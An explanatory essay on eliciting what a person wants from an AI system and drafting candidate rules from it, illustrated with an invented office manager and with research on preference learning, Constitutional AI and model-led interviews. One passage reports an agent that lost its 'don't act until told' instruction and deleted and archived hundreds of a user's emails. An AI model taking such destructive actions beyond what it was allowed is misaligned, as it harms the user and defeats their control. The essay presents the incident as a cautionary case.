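# Learning what a person wants from an AI system and turning it into candidate rules

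## From what a person wants to a rule an AI system can follow

A person who gives work to an AI system usually starts with a sentence or two of plain language, which rarely contains everything they want. One remedy is for an interviewer, human or machine, to find out what the person wants through questions, examples or choices, a step called elicitation. Someone then turns the findings into written rules for the system. *Values & Norms To Align AI*, a discussion paper from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), combines both steps in one question: how to elicit and implement the values and norms that people want AI systems to follow.

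Suppose an office manager, Dana, sets up an assistant for her work account and types, "Handle my email, but don't embarrass me." No system could act on that safely. "Handle" might cover sorting, archiving, deleting, drafting or sending, and Dana hasn't said which of these the assistant may do without her checking first. Whether a message embarrasses her depends on who reads it and on her recent history with that person, and the assistant may have no record of either. The two halves of the instruction also conflict, because the surest way to avoid sending anything embarrassing is to send nothing, which leaves every reply to Dana.

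Dana could try adding prohibitions one at a time, but *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) explains why that works poorly. The paper considers a hypothetical superintelligent machine that searches for whatever scores highest on its stated goal. If the goal omits something people care about, the search can push that thing to an extreme, and forbidding one bad method only makes the machine switch to the closest method still allowed. The argument applies only partly to an ordinary email assistant, which does not search nearly so hard, but Dana's sentence also leaves out most of what Dana wants.

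Clearer wording would help, up to a point, but an agent can lose even a clear instruction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an open-source agent, OpenClaw, to look through her real inbox. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes her instruction: "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to." This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The real one was so large that the agent had to compress its working text to make room. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* calls this context compaction. By Yue's account, the agent lost her instruction at that point, and it trashed and archived hundreds of messages. Dana's instruction would fail even if the agent kept every word of it.

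People commonly use email assistants anyway, and Egbon (2026) warns readers in *Claude can help manage your email inbox* not to let one send messages without their approval. That is already a sensible rule, but it covers only one of the things Dana cares about.

### Terms

Several everyday words for what people want have narrower meanings in this field. The examples are all from the invented Dana.

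| Term | Meaning | Example (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Desideratum (plural desiderata) | Something a person wants to be true of how an AI system behaves, whether or not they have put it into words | No angry client should wait over a weekend for a reply. Dana has never told anyone this. |
| Preference | A ranking of one option above another | Of two replies to a late supplier, Dana would rather send the short one. |
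| Value | Something a person cares about across many situations, often the reason behind their preferences | Discretion about colleagues' private lives |
| Goal | A state of affairs that a person wants to reach | An empty inbox by five on Friday |
| Normative rule | A statement of what a system must, may or must not do under stated conditions | "If a message mentions a colleague's health, do not send it until Dana approves it." |

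Desiderata, preferences, values and goals are facts about Dana, whereas a normative rule is a text that somebody has to write. A usable rule states when it applies and what it requires or forbids, so whoever drafts it has to decide things that Dana left open. Her preference for the shorter of two replies does not show that she wants a short reply to a bereaved colleague. Her value applies to far more situations, but "be discreet" does not settle whether the assistant should forward a sick note to payroll. The draft remains a candidate rule until she and anyone else it affects have accepted it.

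### The procedure

The steps run in this order, again with the invented Dana as the person in question.

1. Elicit her desiderata. A language model can do the interviewing if its instructions lay down a fixed procedure and a fixed form for the answers, an arrangement known as structured prompting. It asks Dana about particular messages and shows her pairs of drafts to choose between.
2. Record what she said and what she chose, and keep her own words apart from the interviewer's reading of them.
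3. Draft candidate rules from the answers, the choices or both. This is rule synthesis.
4. Fix how the rules combine: what exceptions each one has, and which one wins when two apply to the same message.
5. Test the draft on held-out cases, meaning messages that played no part in the drafting, and compare the resulting decisions with Dana's own.
6. Decide whom the rules may bind. Dana can settle how the assistant sorts her newsletters. A rule about how it treats her colleagues' confidences affects people whom nobody has interviewed.

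If a test fails, the drafter returns to an earlier step, often the interview. The last step is there because what a person wants may be bad, even if the drafter has recorded it accurately. SCAI calls alignment to "user intent" a double-edged sword because users can have malicious intents. In SCAI, individuals and companies can choose only within the limits set by global and national norms.

### Learning from choices

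People often choose more easily than they explain. Preference learning is the practice of inferring what a person wants from their choices between options, and most of it rests on one formula, which *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) credits to Bradley and Terry (1952) and describes as the default for training on pairwise choices. Suppose the invented Dana sees two drafts, *a* and *b*. The Bradley–Terry model gives each draft a score *r* and sets the probability that she picks *a* at

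$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so a score has meaning only in comparison with another. For example, scores of 1.4 and 0.4 give the same probability as scores of 101 and 100.

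In practice, the choices are known and the formula is used to estimate the scores. The fitting procedure looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. It does this by minimizing the total penalty, where the penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the person picked. If the draft Dana picked had a lead of 1, the penalty is 0.31. If it trailed by 1, the penalty is 1.31, and the fitting raises that draft's score relative to the other. If she had picked the short draft over the long one in 73 of 100 similar pairs, the best-fitting difference would be about 1. If she had picked it every time, no finite difference would fit best, since a larger lead would always make her choices slightly more probable. A few unanimous choices therefore show which option a person prefers but give almost no information about how strongly they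 prefer it.

A reward model extends this to texts that nobody has compared, scoring each output by predicting how much people will prefer it. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers usually build one by adding a small layer to a language model, so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and its reply, and then training it on pairs of chosen and rejected replies. The book reports that the reward model for InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose training recipe ChatGPT inherited, was trained on 33,000 prompts, whereas Dana might be willing to work through thirty.

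The formula also assumes more orderly preferences than most people have. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists its assumptions, which it says real data often violate: preferences are transitive, one score captures them, only the difference between scores matters, and each comparison is independent of the others. Dana might prefer a warm draft to a brief one and the brief one to a formal one, then choose the formal one over the warm one because the last pair reminded her that the recipient sits on the board. Giving each draft a single score cannot reproduce that cycle. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the formula as a local approximation, not a claim that human values are literally one number, and recommends judging a reward model by how well it predicts held-out choices.

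### Why write rules at all

Developers can train a reward model on people's choices and then train an assistant to score well on it, without writing down any rules. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave an influential reason to write them down, which is that training on human feedback typically uses tens of thousands of preference labels, and nobody can read and summarise that many. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, replaced the human labels about harm with a constitution, a list of written principles used to guide, train or judge an AI system. Theirs had 16 short principles for each stage of training.

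In the first stage, a model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised its own answer using a randomly chosen principle, rewrote it, and repeated the process. The researchers then trained a fresh model on the rewrites. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of answers and chose the better one according to a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these 182,831 choices and 135,296 human judgements of helpfulness, and used it to supply the reward for further training. Crowdworkers found the finished assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm. This comparison somewhat favours the method, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer replies that explained a refusal over evasive ones, whereas the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion.

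Written rules have practical advantages for someone like the invented Dana. She and her colleagues can read the rule about colleagues' health and object to it. If she switches to another company's assistant, she can take the list of rules with her, which she could hardly do with the internal weights of a reward model. Developers can also edit the rules when a model behaves badly. Too much training made some of Bai and colleagues' models harsh, or prone to telling people "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote principles to discourage overreaction, and the behaviour seemed to improve, although they judged this by impression and reported no measurement.

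But rules leave a great deal unsaid. One of the 16 principles is to give the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say", and to apply it the model has to rely almost entirely on what it already learned about wisdom and politeness. Bai and colleagues found that using more principles did not raise the harmlessness scores of the rewritten answers. That is consistent with the model supplying most of the substance itself, but many of the principles were also similar, so the extra ones may have added little. Dana may have a sense of how warm to be with each client that she could never put into words. Her choices between drafts would reveal it even though her list of rules would leave it out, so choices are worth collecting even when the end product is text.

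A finished list still needs an executor, meaning whatever applies the rules to a case and returns a decision. There are four common arrangements:

- A developer puts the rule in the system's prompt, the text that the model reads before it starts work.
- A second model acts as judge and uses the rule as its criterion for accepting or rejecting a draft.
- Developers turn such verdicts into a training reward, as in Constitutional AI, so that the rule shapes the model before anyone uses it.
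- Software outside the model checks each action against the rule, and blocks a "send" or "delete" command until the condition holds.

Yue gave the instruction in a prompt. Hindustan Times reports that the agent afterwards wrote a "hard rule" in a memory file to show its plan and get approval before acting. The model still has to read that rule and might lose it. A block in the mail software would not have depended on the agent's memory.

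### Earlier work, and a different end product

Constitutional AI used principles that its researchers chose in what they described as a fairly ad hoc way. The question of how to get such content from the people a system serves is older. Soares suggested that a system could perhaps learn what to value from labelled examples, just as programmers can train a system to find a cat in a video even though nobody can write a formal test for one. He worried that people leave out of the examples whatever seems too obvious to label. A safe system would have to detect these gaps and query its operators, who might not know the answer.

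Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a fuller procedure in a 2019 research agenda, which he explains in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). He had helped to prove that behaviour alone cannot reveal what a person wants without some assumption about how rational they are. If Dana answers a rude client at midnight, she may want fast replies, or she may have had a lapse she wishes she could undo. Armstrong therefore looks for partial preferences in people's mental models, where they picture one option as better than another. Someone going to a film would rather bring a friend, but this preference leaves out nearly everything else in the world, so no general rule follows from it.

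The other half of the agenda combines a person's preferences. By default, preferences about the world are added together, while preferences about what sort of person one is are combined so that none of them loses too much. A person's views about their own preferences can override these defaults. Armstrong calls human values contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined. He thinks underdefinition is the hard problem, because people have no preference about a situation they have never considered. He wants the result to be a utility function, which gives every outcome a number on a single scale, because it would be stable. He thinks the demand for consistency pushes any set of preferences towards a utility function sooner or later, and he would rather build a good one than let preferences drift.

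A rule list is much looser than a utility function, which ranks any two outcomes, including ones Dana never imagined, and fixes every trade-off, such as how much awkwardness is worth accepting to avoid an hour's delay. A reward model is similar to a utility function in that it returns a number for any text. A rule list covers only the cases that match its conditions, and it needs a separate procedure to turn its verdicts into a decision. But Dana can read it, and she can change one line without recalculating the rest. Philosophers dispute whether preferences are the right thing to aim at, and choosing rules over a utility function does not settle that.

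Suppose Dana's list requires the assistant to answer every client's question within a day and forbids it from sending any figure without her approval. On Friday afternoon a client asks for a price, and Dana can't be reached until Monday. The assistant cannot obey both rules. With a utility function, it would still choose an action, though possibly a bad one.

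## Interviewing a person with a language model

The invented Dana could have settled the Friday conflict in one sentence if somebody had raised it beforehand. She probably wouldn't have raised it herself, because people who describe their preferences in writing tend to stop early. According to *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), the prompts that people wrote averaged 239 characters, about forty words, and a model working from those prompts predicted people less well than a model working from data. Prompts that an AI system wrote averaged 1,546 characters, and a model working from them predicted people almost as well as the model working from data.

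A language model can write the interview questions. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) calls this generative active task elicitation, or GATE. The model reads a description of the subject and the transcript so far, then writes the next question. When the interview ends, a model reads the whole transcript and predicts how the person would judge new cases. Nobody retrains the model, so all its information about the person is in the transcript.

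GATE combines features of two older methods, prompting and active learning. A person writing a prompt can say anything they like, but no one asks about what they leave out. In active learning, an algorithm picks the most informative example from a fixed pool, asks the person to label it, and uses the label to pick the next one. It can't ask about anything outside the pool. A GATE interviewer also uses earlier answers to choose its next question, but it can ask about anything that can be put into words.

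### What a good interview minimizes

An interview should cost the person little and leave the model in close agreement with them. GATE's objective puts the two aims into one sum. Let *f* be the person's judgement, a function that takes a case and returns an answer. An interviewing method $\mathcal{E}$ questions that person, $H_f$, and produces a specification *s*, such as a transcript. A model uses *s* to make its own predictions, $\hat f(s)$. The best method is the one that minimizes

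$$\mathbb{E}_{H_f}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim \mathcal{E}(H_f)}\big[\alpha\, C(s)+\beta\, A(f,\hat f(s))\big]$$

*C* measures the person's effort, for instance the number of words they type. *A* is the distance between their judgements and the model's predictions, so a lower value means closer agreement. The weights α and β set how much *C* and *A* count, and the two expectations average over people and over the interviews each person might have.

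In an example with invented numbers, the assistant would decide 20 messages in 100 differently from Dana after a five-minute interview, and 15 after a fifteen-minute interview. If a wrong decision counts as much as a minute of her time, the totals are 25 for the short interview and 30 for the long one, so the short one is better. If a wrong decision counts three times as much as a minute, the totals are 65 and 60, so the long one is better. The best interview length therefore depends on how much mistakes matter to the person relative to their time, which the interviewer could ask about.

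Li and colleagues gave each method five minutes and compared how much it learned, rather than optimizing this sum directly.

### Three kinds of question

The first kind is an invented case for the person to judge. In the study, the model made up an article about fusion cuisine and asked whether the participant would want to read it. Such cases are good for finding exceptions because they present situations people might never have considered. But a yes-or-no answer settles only one case and gives no reason. If the invented Dana says the assistant should not forward a particular sick note to payroll, she may be objecting to the recipient, the attachment or the timing.

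A yes-or-no question, such as whether someone enjoys articles about health, covers a whole class of cases and takes little effort to answer. It works well for permissions, like whether the assistant may archive newsletters without asking. But a short answer is easy to misread. One participant in the study answered "no" when asked whether an email address should contain at least one period after the @ symbol, then accepted an address that had one. The researchers treat the answer as noise, though the participant may have meant only that the period is optional.

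Open questions ask the person to answer in their own words and often to give reasons. They bring out the broadest information, including values that apply across many situations, but they can be vague or tiring. Dana would probably give a poor answer to "What matters to you in an email?", but "Tell me about an email that went wrong" gives her a specific event to recall.

In early trials, the researchers also let people talk freely with the model. It repeated itself, became incoherent, or followed the latest remark and lost track of the main task. Limiting it to one type of question helped.

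### What the GATE experiment found

In the revised version of the work, published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment with 388 participants. Most came through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant used one method in one subject area for up to five minutes, then judged a set of held-out cases. One group judged 16 online articles, another 28 situations in which someone might steal a loaf of bread, and a third 54 strings that might be valid email addresses. The email task concerns the format of addresses, which is very different from deciding how to answer a client.

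The June 2023 version of GPT-4 both asked the questions and made the predictions. For each test case, it gave a probability that the participant would say yes. The score was the probability it gave the participant's actual answer, so a prediction of 0.8 scored 0.8 if they said yes and 0.2 if they said no. The researchers tracked how far this score rose above its starting level, minute by minute, and took the area under the curve. A method that learned quickly therefore scored higher than one that reached the same level later.

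By this measure, open questions did better than user-written prompts for articles and email addresses, and about equally well for the bread scenarios. The advantage on email addresses arose partly because the written prompts left GPT-4 slightly worse at predicting than it had been with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk but later accepted one ending in .edu, a self-contradiction that needs separate treatment. The 2023 preprint grouped all three kinds of question together and found that they did better than written prompts in 7 of 10 comparisons by this measure, and in 6 of 10 by the score at the end.

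The interviews' advantage was mostly in speed. Their scores rose quickly and then levelled off, so after five minutes they were still generally ahead, but often not by a statistically significant margin. Results with other models were mixed. Mixtral, an open model, did about as well as GPT-4 on articles. When GPT-4o read the original transcripts, open questions kept their lead on articles but fell behind on email addresses, apparently because GPT-4o took careless answers more literally.

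Participants found interviews no more demanding than writing a prompt, and often less so. Those who wrote prompts also overestimated how complete their prompts were. On a seven-point scale, those describing their taste in articles rated their prompts' coverage at 5.3 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. For the bread scenarios, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. I think this is the most useful result for someone in Dana's position, because it suggests that people's confidence in their instructions is a poor guide to whether they are finished writing them.

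These results are dated because GPT-4 is several generations old. Each combination of method and subject had only 19 to 31 participants, all English speakers from the United States.

### What models fail to ask about

In *ReqElicitGym*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that seven newer models were poor interviewers. Their test covers 101 requests for websites. Each request gives a short description, such as a site that searches for stocks and generates reports, and leaves out an average of six further requirements. The model being tested must uncover these by asking one question per turn, for at most 20 turns, and it decides when to stop. Another language model plays the client and reveals a requirement only when a question relates to it.

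DeepSeek V3.2 did best, uncovering 32% of the hidden requirements, while the other models uncovered between 8% and 20%. When the models reasoned step by step before each question, they asked useful questions earlier but did not reliably uncover more requirements. DeepSeek's result fell to 19% because it stopped after about six turns instead of eleven.

The models found almost none of the hidden requirements about visual style. DeepSeek found 48% of those about how users interact with the site and 46% of those about its content, but only 1% of those about style, and no model found more than 1% of the style requirements in either setting. The closest equivalent in Dana's email is tone, and a model that chooses its own questions may never ask about it. Nobody has shown that tone is as neglected as page layout, but asking about it takes little time.

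The models also stopped too early or too late. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2 used nearly all 20 turns in almost every interview and found 13% of the requirements. Qwen3 found the same share in about four turns, so most of GPT-5.2's extra questions were evidently unproductive. Other models stopped with most of the requirements still hidden.

These numbers are less certain because the client was simulated. Jin and colleagues compared the simulated client with real people in 33 recorded interviews and found good agreement about when to reveal a requirement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). But the simulated client was instructed to volunteer nothing. Real clients mention things nobody asked about, so a model might learn more from them. I trust the comparison between style and content more than the exact percentages, because both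 were measured with the same simulated client.

The choice of interviewing model also matters. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (De Lima and Yang, 2026) examined which information 11 open-weight models tend to seek. The study treated short arguments on 71 controversial topics as views that an interviewee might hold. At each step, a model scored seven of these views on how worthwhile they were to pursue, and the simulation pursued the highest-scoring one. A coin flip decided whether the imaginary interviewee held that view. After the first step, four of the seven candidates came from the current topic and three from others, so the model could either stay on the topic or switch to another.

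Over 100 steps, Phi-4-mini covered 23 topics on average and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 covered 45. Random selection covered 33. Nobody had told the models to prefer breadth or depth. An interviewer built on Phi-4-mini might spend its whole session on Dana's newsletters, while one built on Qwen2.5 might raise many topics without learning enough about most of them.

Some of the larger models gave lower scores to views that resembled something the interviewee had already confirmed, but only when the prompt included a statement that repeated information was worth less. With that statement, showing the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 the earlier answers cut its average score for such views from 0.82 to 0.26. Without it, the score fell only from 0.90 to 0.89. The 7-billion-parameter version did not lower its scores in either case. The simulation contained no real questions and no real people,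 so it shows which views the models score highly but is little evidence of how well they would interview anyone.

Li and colleagues saw something similar with a real participant. Once it came up that the participant liked post-apocalyptic fiction, Mixtral's questions covered little else for more than ten turns. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, the next question was about running as preparation for emergencies.

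### How questions affect the person answering

Being asked good questions can make people less careful about the recommendation that follows. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an AI assistant, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. Half first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences, and the other half went straight to the recommendation. In two of each person's three scenarios, the recommendation broke a stated requirement. For instance, someone who preferred to install the lock themselves might be offered one they could install, but that would take two weeks to arrive when the scenario required installation within one.

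| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Felt that the assistant understood their needs (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because the recommendations followed people's answers and suited them better. But people also missed more faults, mostly in the parts they had been asked about. Among those who answered questions, 60% accepted a recommendation with a fault in one of those parts, compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere. They pointed out the fault in 23% of the first group of cases and 37% of the second. General trust in the assistant did not differ, so the effect seems specific to the task.

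The researchers offer two explanations but cannot tell them apart. Completing an exchange may make a matter feel settled, or people may skim a paragraph that visibly reflects their own choice. Either would be a problem for an interviewer that ends by showing Dana a tidy summary and asking whether it looks right. The study tested recommendations, not interview summaries, so I am inferring that the problem carries over, but I think the inference is safe enough to design around.

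### A procedure

The procedure below draws on these findings, and on judgement where they leave gaps. The procedure itself has not been tested. It starts with a prompt for the model, written here for the email of Dana, a fictional person.

> You are interviewing Dana to find out how she wants an assistant to handle her work email. Do not give advice, and do not write rules yet. Ask one short question at a time, in everyday words. Cover each of these areas before going deep into any: what the assistant may do without asking, people who need special care, private information, deadlines, tone, and what to do when Dana cannot be reached. Do not assume an answer is complete, but repeating a question she has already answered is rarely useful. If she changes the subject, follow her, and come back later to whatever is missing. For each wish, record the situation, what she wants, how strongly she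 wants it, any exceptions, and her exact words. If you do not know something, write "not asked" instead of guessing.

The list of areas is included because models leave things out, and it covers tone because they did so badly with style. The sentence about repetition is based on De Lima and Yang's result. Someone who knows the work has to choose the areas, since an interviewer for a hospital pharmacy would need different ones.

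The questions then go in this order:

1. Open with a real event. Ask for a recent message that went badly, and what should have happened instead.
2. Use yes-or-no questions to fix what the assistant may do on its own.
3. Invent cases close to the boundary of what she has just said, changing one detail at a time so that her answer shows which detail mattered.
4. Ask for a counterexample: "When would it be wrong to do that?" If she can't think of one, offer a case and let her judge it.
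5. Ask about strength by comparing mistakes. People find "how important is this, from one to ten?" hard to answer consistently, and "which of these two errors would annoy you more?" is closer to a choice they might really face.
6. For tone, show two short drafts and ask which she would send, then ask why.

The model repeats steps 2 to 5 for each wish. It could choose questions by calculating what each would reveal, but a fixed order needs no calculation and is easier to check afterwards.

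The interview stops when every area has either an entry or a clear "I don't mind", and the last three questions have added nothing to the record. It also stops after 20 questions, or whenever Dana has had enough. The numbers three and 20 are judgement calls, but the limits should be explicit because the models in ReqElicitGym were bad at judging when to stop. CLIPR, a method from *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), likewise gives its interviewer a message budget and a signal for ending early, before any rules are drafted.

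The interview ends with a read-back. The model reads out each entry and, before asking Dana to approve it, describes a new situation that the entry should settle and asks her what the assistant should do. It then tells her what the record implies, and they resolve any difference. Areas that the interview covered at length need this most, because those are where Zheng and colleagues' participants missed the most faults. The model also lists whatever it did not ask about, so that no one mistakes a long record for a complete one.

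### Dana's interview and the record

At one point in the invented interview, the model asks Dana about a recent email that went wrong. She remembers a client who wrote on a Friday evening, furious that he had been invoiced twice. Nobody answered until Monday, and by then he had rung her boss. The model asks what should have happened on the Friday. "Just something that says we've seen it," she says. The model asks whether the assistant may send that without showing her first, and she answers, "Yes, if that's all it says."

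Next the model generates a hypothetical case. A calm client asks for a price on Friday at four, and Dana can't be reached until Monday. Should the assistant wait, send last year's price, or reply that a price will follow on Monday? Dana answers, "The last one, but take out Monday. I might be off." Her answer settles the conflict between replying within a day and never sending a figure without her approval. It also shows that her wish wasn't only about angry clients.

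The model asks Dana when even a short acknowledgement would be wrong. "If they mention a lawyer," she says. "Then nothing goes out until I've seen it." The model then asks whether she would mind more if the assistant acknowledged a message that didn't need it, or missed one that did. She would much rather it sent one too many, except when a lawyer is involved, where she wants no mistakes. Finally, it shows her two openings for a reply to an angry client. She says "We apologise for any inconvenience caused" "sounds like a parking fine", and picks "I'm sorry this has gone wrong".

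At this point the first entry in the record covers messages that arrive "over a weekend". In the read-back, the model describes a Wednesday when Dana is away on a training course until Friday and a client writes with a question. She says at once that the assistant should acknowledge it. The record was wrong, although she might well have nodded at the word "weekend" in a summary, since both of her examples had happened on a Friday. The corrected record looks like this:

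| Situation | Wish | Strength | Exceptions | Her own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A client writes and Dana can't answer within a day | Send a short acknowledgement without asking her, with no price and no date | Strong. She would rather send one too many than miss one. | The client mentions a lawyer | "Just something that says we've seen it." |
| A client mentions a lawyer | Send nothing until Dana has read the message | Absolute | None found | "Then nothing goes out until I've seen it." |
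| The assistant apologises to an angry client | Use plain, personal wording | Not asked | Not asked | "The other one sounds like a parking fine." |

The "wish" column is in the interviewer's words and the last column is in Dana's, so anyone who doubts an entry can check what she said. "None found" means that the model asked for an exception and she couldn't think of one, while "not asked" means that the model hasn't asked for one yet. The third entry is narrow because it rests on a single choice between two drafts. Dana has said nothing yet about how the assistant should write to her colleagues, or about their health, and the interview has several areas left to cover.

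## Choosing the next question by what it would reveal

The questions in the interview procedure above follow a fixed order. An interviewer can instead calculate how much each possible question would reveal, on average, and ask the one that would reveal most. Statisticians call this Bayesian experimental design. The calculation requires a list of hypotheses about what the person wants, a probability for each, and an estimate of how often people answer wrongly.

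Dana, the invented office manager, has settled how the assistant should handle short acknowledgements to clients and messages that mention a lawyer. She has not said whether it may send her other email without showing her first. Suppose the interviewer considers three possibilities: she wants it to ask her before every message (probability 0.5), only before messages to outsiders (0.3), or never (0.2). These starting probabilities, called the prior, might come from records of other office managers or from a guess.

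### Updating after an answer

Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each hypothesis *h* once the person has given answer *a* to question *q*:

$$P(h\mid a,q)=\frac{P(a\mid h,q)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'}P(a\mid h',q)\,P(h')}$$

The term $P(a\mid h,q)$ is the probability of answer $a$ to question $q$ if hypothesis $h$ is true. Suppose people give the wrong answer 10% of the time, and the question is whether an internal message may go out unchecked. If Dana wants to see every message, she says "no" with probability 0.9. Under either of the other hypotheses, she would say "no" only by mistake, with probability 0.1.

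She says "no". Multiplying each prior by the probability of that answer gives 0.45, 0.03 and 0.02. Dividing each of these by their sum, 0.50, gives the new probabilities.

| Hypothesis (invented example) | Before | After "no" | After "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before every message | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Ask only before messages to outsiders | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Never ask | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

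The interviewer needs to allow for mistakes in Dana's answers because otherwise a single mistake would reduce the probability of the true hypothesis to zero, and no later answer could raise it.

### Scoring a question before asking it

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, $H=-\sum_h P(h)\log_2 P(h)$, which is zero when one hypothesis is certain and grows as the probabilities spread out. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Dana's three hypotheses start at 1.49 bits. A "no" about internal messages would leave 0.57 bits and a "yes" would leave 1.34. The two answers are equally likely beforehand, so the average is 0.95, and the question should remove about 0.53 bits. That reduction is its expected information gain:

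$$\mathrm{EIG}(q)=H[P(h)]-\sum_a P(a\mid q)\,H[P(h\mid a,q)]$$

Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, give an equivalent form that is often easier to calculate:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q)=H[P(a\mid q)]-\sum_h P(h)\,H[P(a\mid h,q)]$$

The interviewer calculates the expected information gain from a question by taking the uncertainty about the answer and subtracting what would remain even if Dana's wish were known. For the internal message, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. The 10% error rate accounts for 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits. For a client message, only "never ask" predicts a "yes". The chance of a "yes" is 26%, the uncertainty is 0.83 bits, and the gain is 0.36 bits. The interviewer should therefore ask about internal messages first.

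The best next question depends on Dana's answer. After a "yes", asking about client messages would gain 0.49 bits. After a "no", it would gain only 0.09, while repeating the question about internal messages would gain 0.21, because a second "no" would make a slip very unlikely. But this assumes that mistakes are independent. If Dana misunderstood "internal" the first time, she will probably misunderstand it again, so asking about a specific message to a named colleague is a better check than repeating the question.

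The scores can also help decide when to stop. *VISTA* (2026), a method for inferring people's values from a few survey answers, stops asking questions when the best remaining score falls below a set fraction of the person's first score. With a threshold of one fifth and no repeated questions, Dana's interviewer would stop after the "no". VISTA also scores each question by what the answer would reveal about the particular responses it is meant to predict, which would avoid questions about kinds of email Dana never receives.

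Choosing the best single question each time can still produce a poor sequence, because a question that reveals little by itself can make a later one more useful. For example, asking Dana whom she counts as an outsider reveals nothing about permissions, but it would make the question about outsiders much clearer. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes the general problem. *Preference Construction* (2025) addresses it by searching a tree of possible questions and answers several steps ahead, which takes more computation.

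### Letting a language model supply the features

Dana's emails differ in many ways besides who receives them, and someone has to decide which differences to consider. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to make that decision for OPEN, their system for recommending news articles. GPT-4 read a description of the task, listed ten relevant features, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranked them by importance.

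A hypothesis in OPEN is a set of weights, one for each feature, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the weights into the probability that a person chooses one article over another. There are infinitely many such sets, so the software keeps a random sample of them, called personas. After each answer, it gives more influence to the personas that made the answer likely, then draws a fresh sample around them. The prior allows a wider range of weights for the features GPT-4 ranks highest.

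Each question compares two options that have two features each. Ten features give 45 possible options and 990 pairs, few enough for the software to score them all. GPT-4 then turns the pair with the best score into an ordinary question with an example article for each option.

In the experiment, 39 to 48 people in each condition answered questions for five minutes and then chose between *New York Times* articles in 15 pairs. As in the GATE study, methods scored higher if they improved their predictions early. OPEN did better than every alternative. Its questions led to better predictions than comparisons that GPT-4 chose by itself, and its weights predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did from the same answers. The results were much worse when participants saw the bare lists of features without GPT-4's wording, and one of these participants reported being "thoroughly confused".

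Open questions did far better than comparisons when GPT-4 made the predictions for both. They did worse than OPEN overall because OPEN's Bayesian model could not process free text, so it could not use their answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence for keeping explicit weights, but weaker evidence for restricting people to comparisons. It also covered only one subject, with a fixed list of features.

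Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2024), in *MAPLE*, combined free text with choices for agents that plan car journeys or do household tasks. The person first describes what they want, for example a safe and scenic route with little concern for time. A language model proposes several sets of weights that fit the description, and the person then chooses between pairs of routes. The two kinds of evidence combine as

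$$P(w\mid \text{choices},\text{words})\propto P(\text{choices}\mid w)\,P(w\mid \text{words})$$

where *w* is a set of weights. The Bradley–Terry formula supplies the first factor and the language model supplies the second.

MAPLE predicted simulated users' choices better than a method that learned from choices alone, though in route planning the gap narrowed as choices accumulated. In the household task, with five pieces of feedback, MAPLE was 92% accurate using a small Mistral model, compared with 82% for the choices-only method. With GPT-4o-mini, MAPLE was only 83% accurate, and its plans were much worse than the choices-only method's because the model badly misread certain instructions. An explicit description therefore helps only if the model interprets it correctly, and a few choices may not be enough to correct a misreading.

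### How much the choice of question adds

The clearest gains come from 20 Questions, a game with a definite answer. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) had language models play it. GPT-4o identified the hidden animal in 45% of games when the prompt only told it to ask informative questions, and in 93% when software chose its questions by expected information gain. Across six models and three categories, the average improvement was 37 percentage points.

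Most of the difficulty came from keeping track of earlier answers. GPT-4o often proposed animals those answers had already ruled out. BED-LLM therefore checks each hypothesis against the whole history, discards the ones that don't fit, and gives the rest equal probability. Without that check, GPT-4o's success rate fell to 25%, even though the software still calculated information gain. When GPT-4o had the checked list but chose the question itself, its success rate was 70%.

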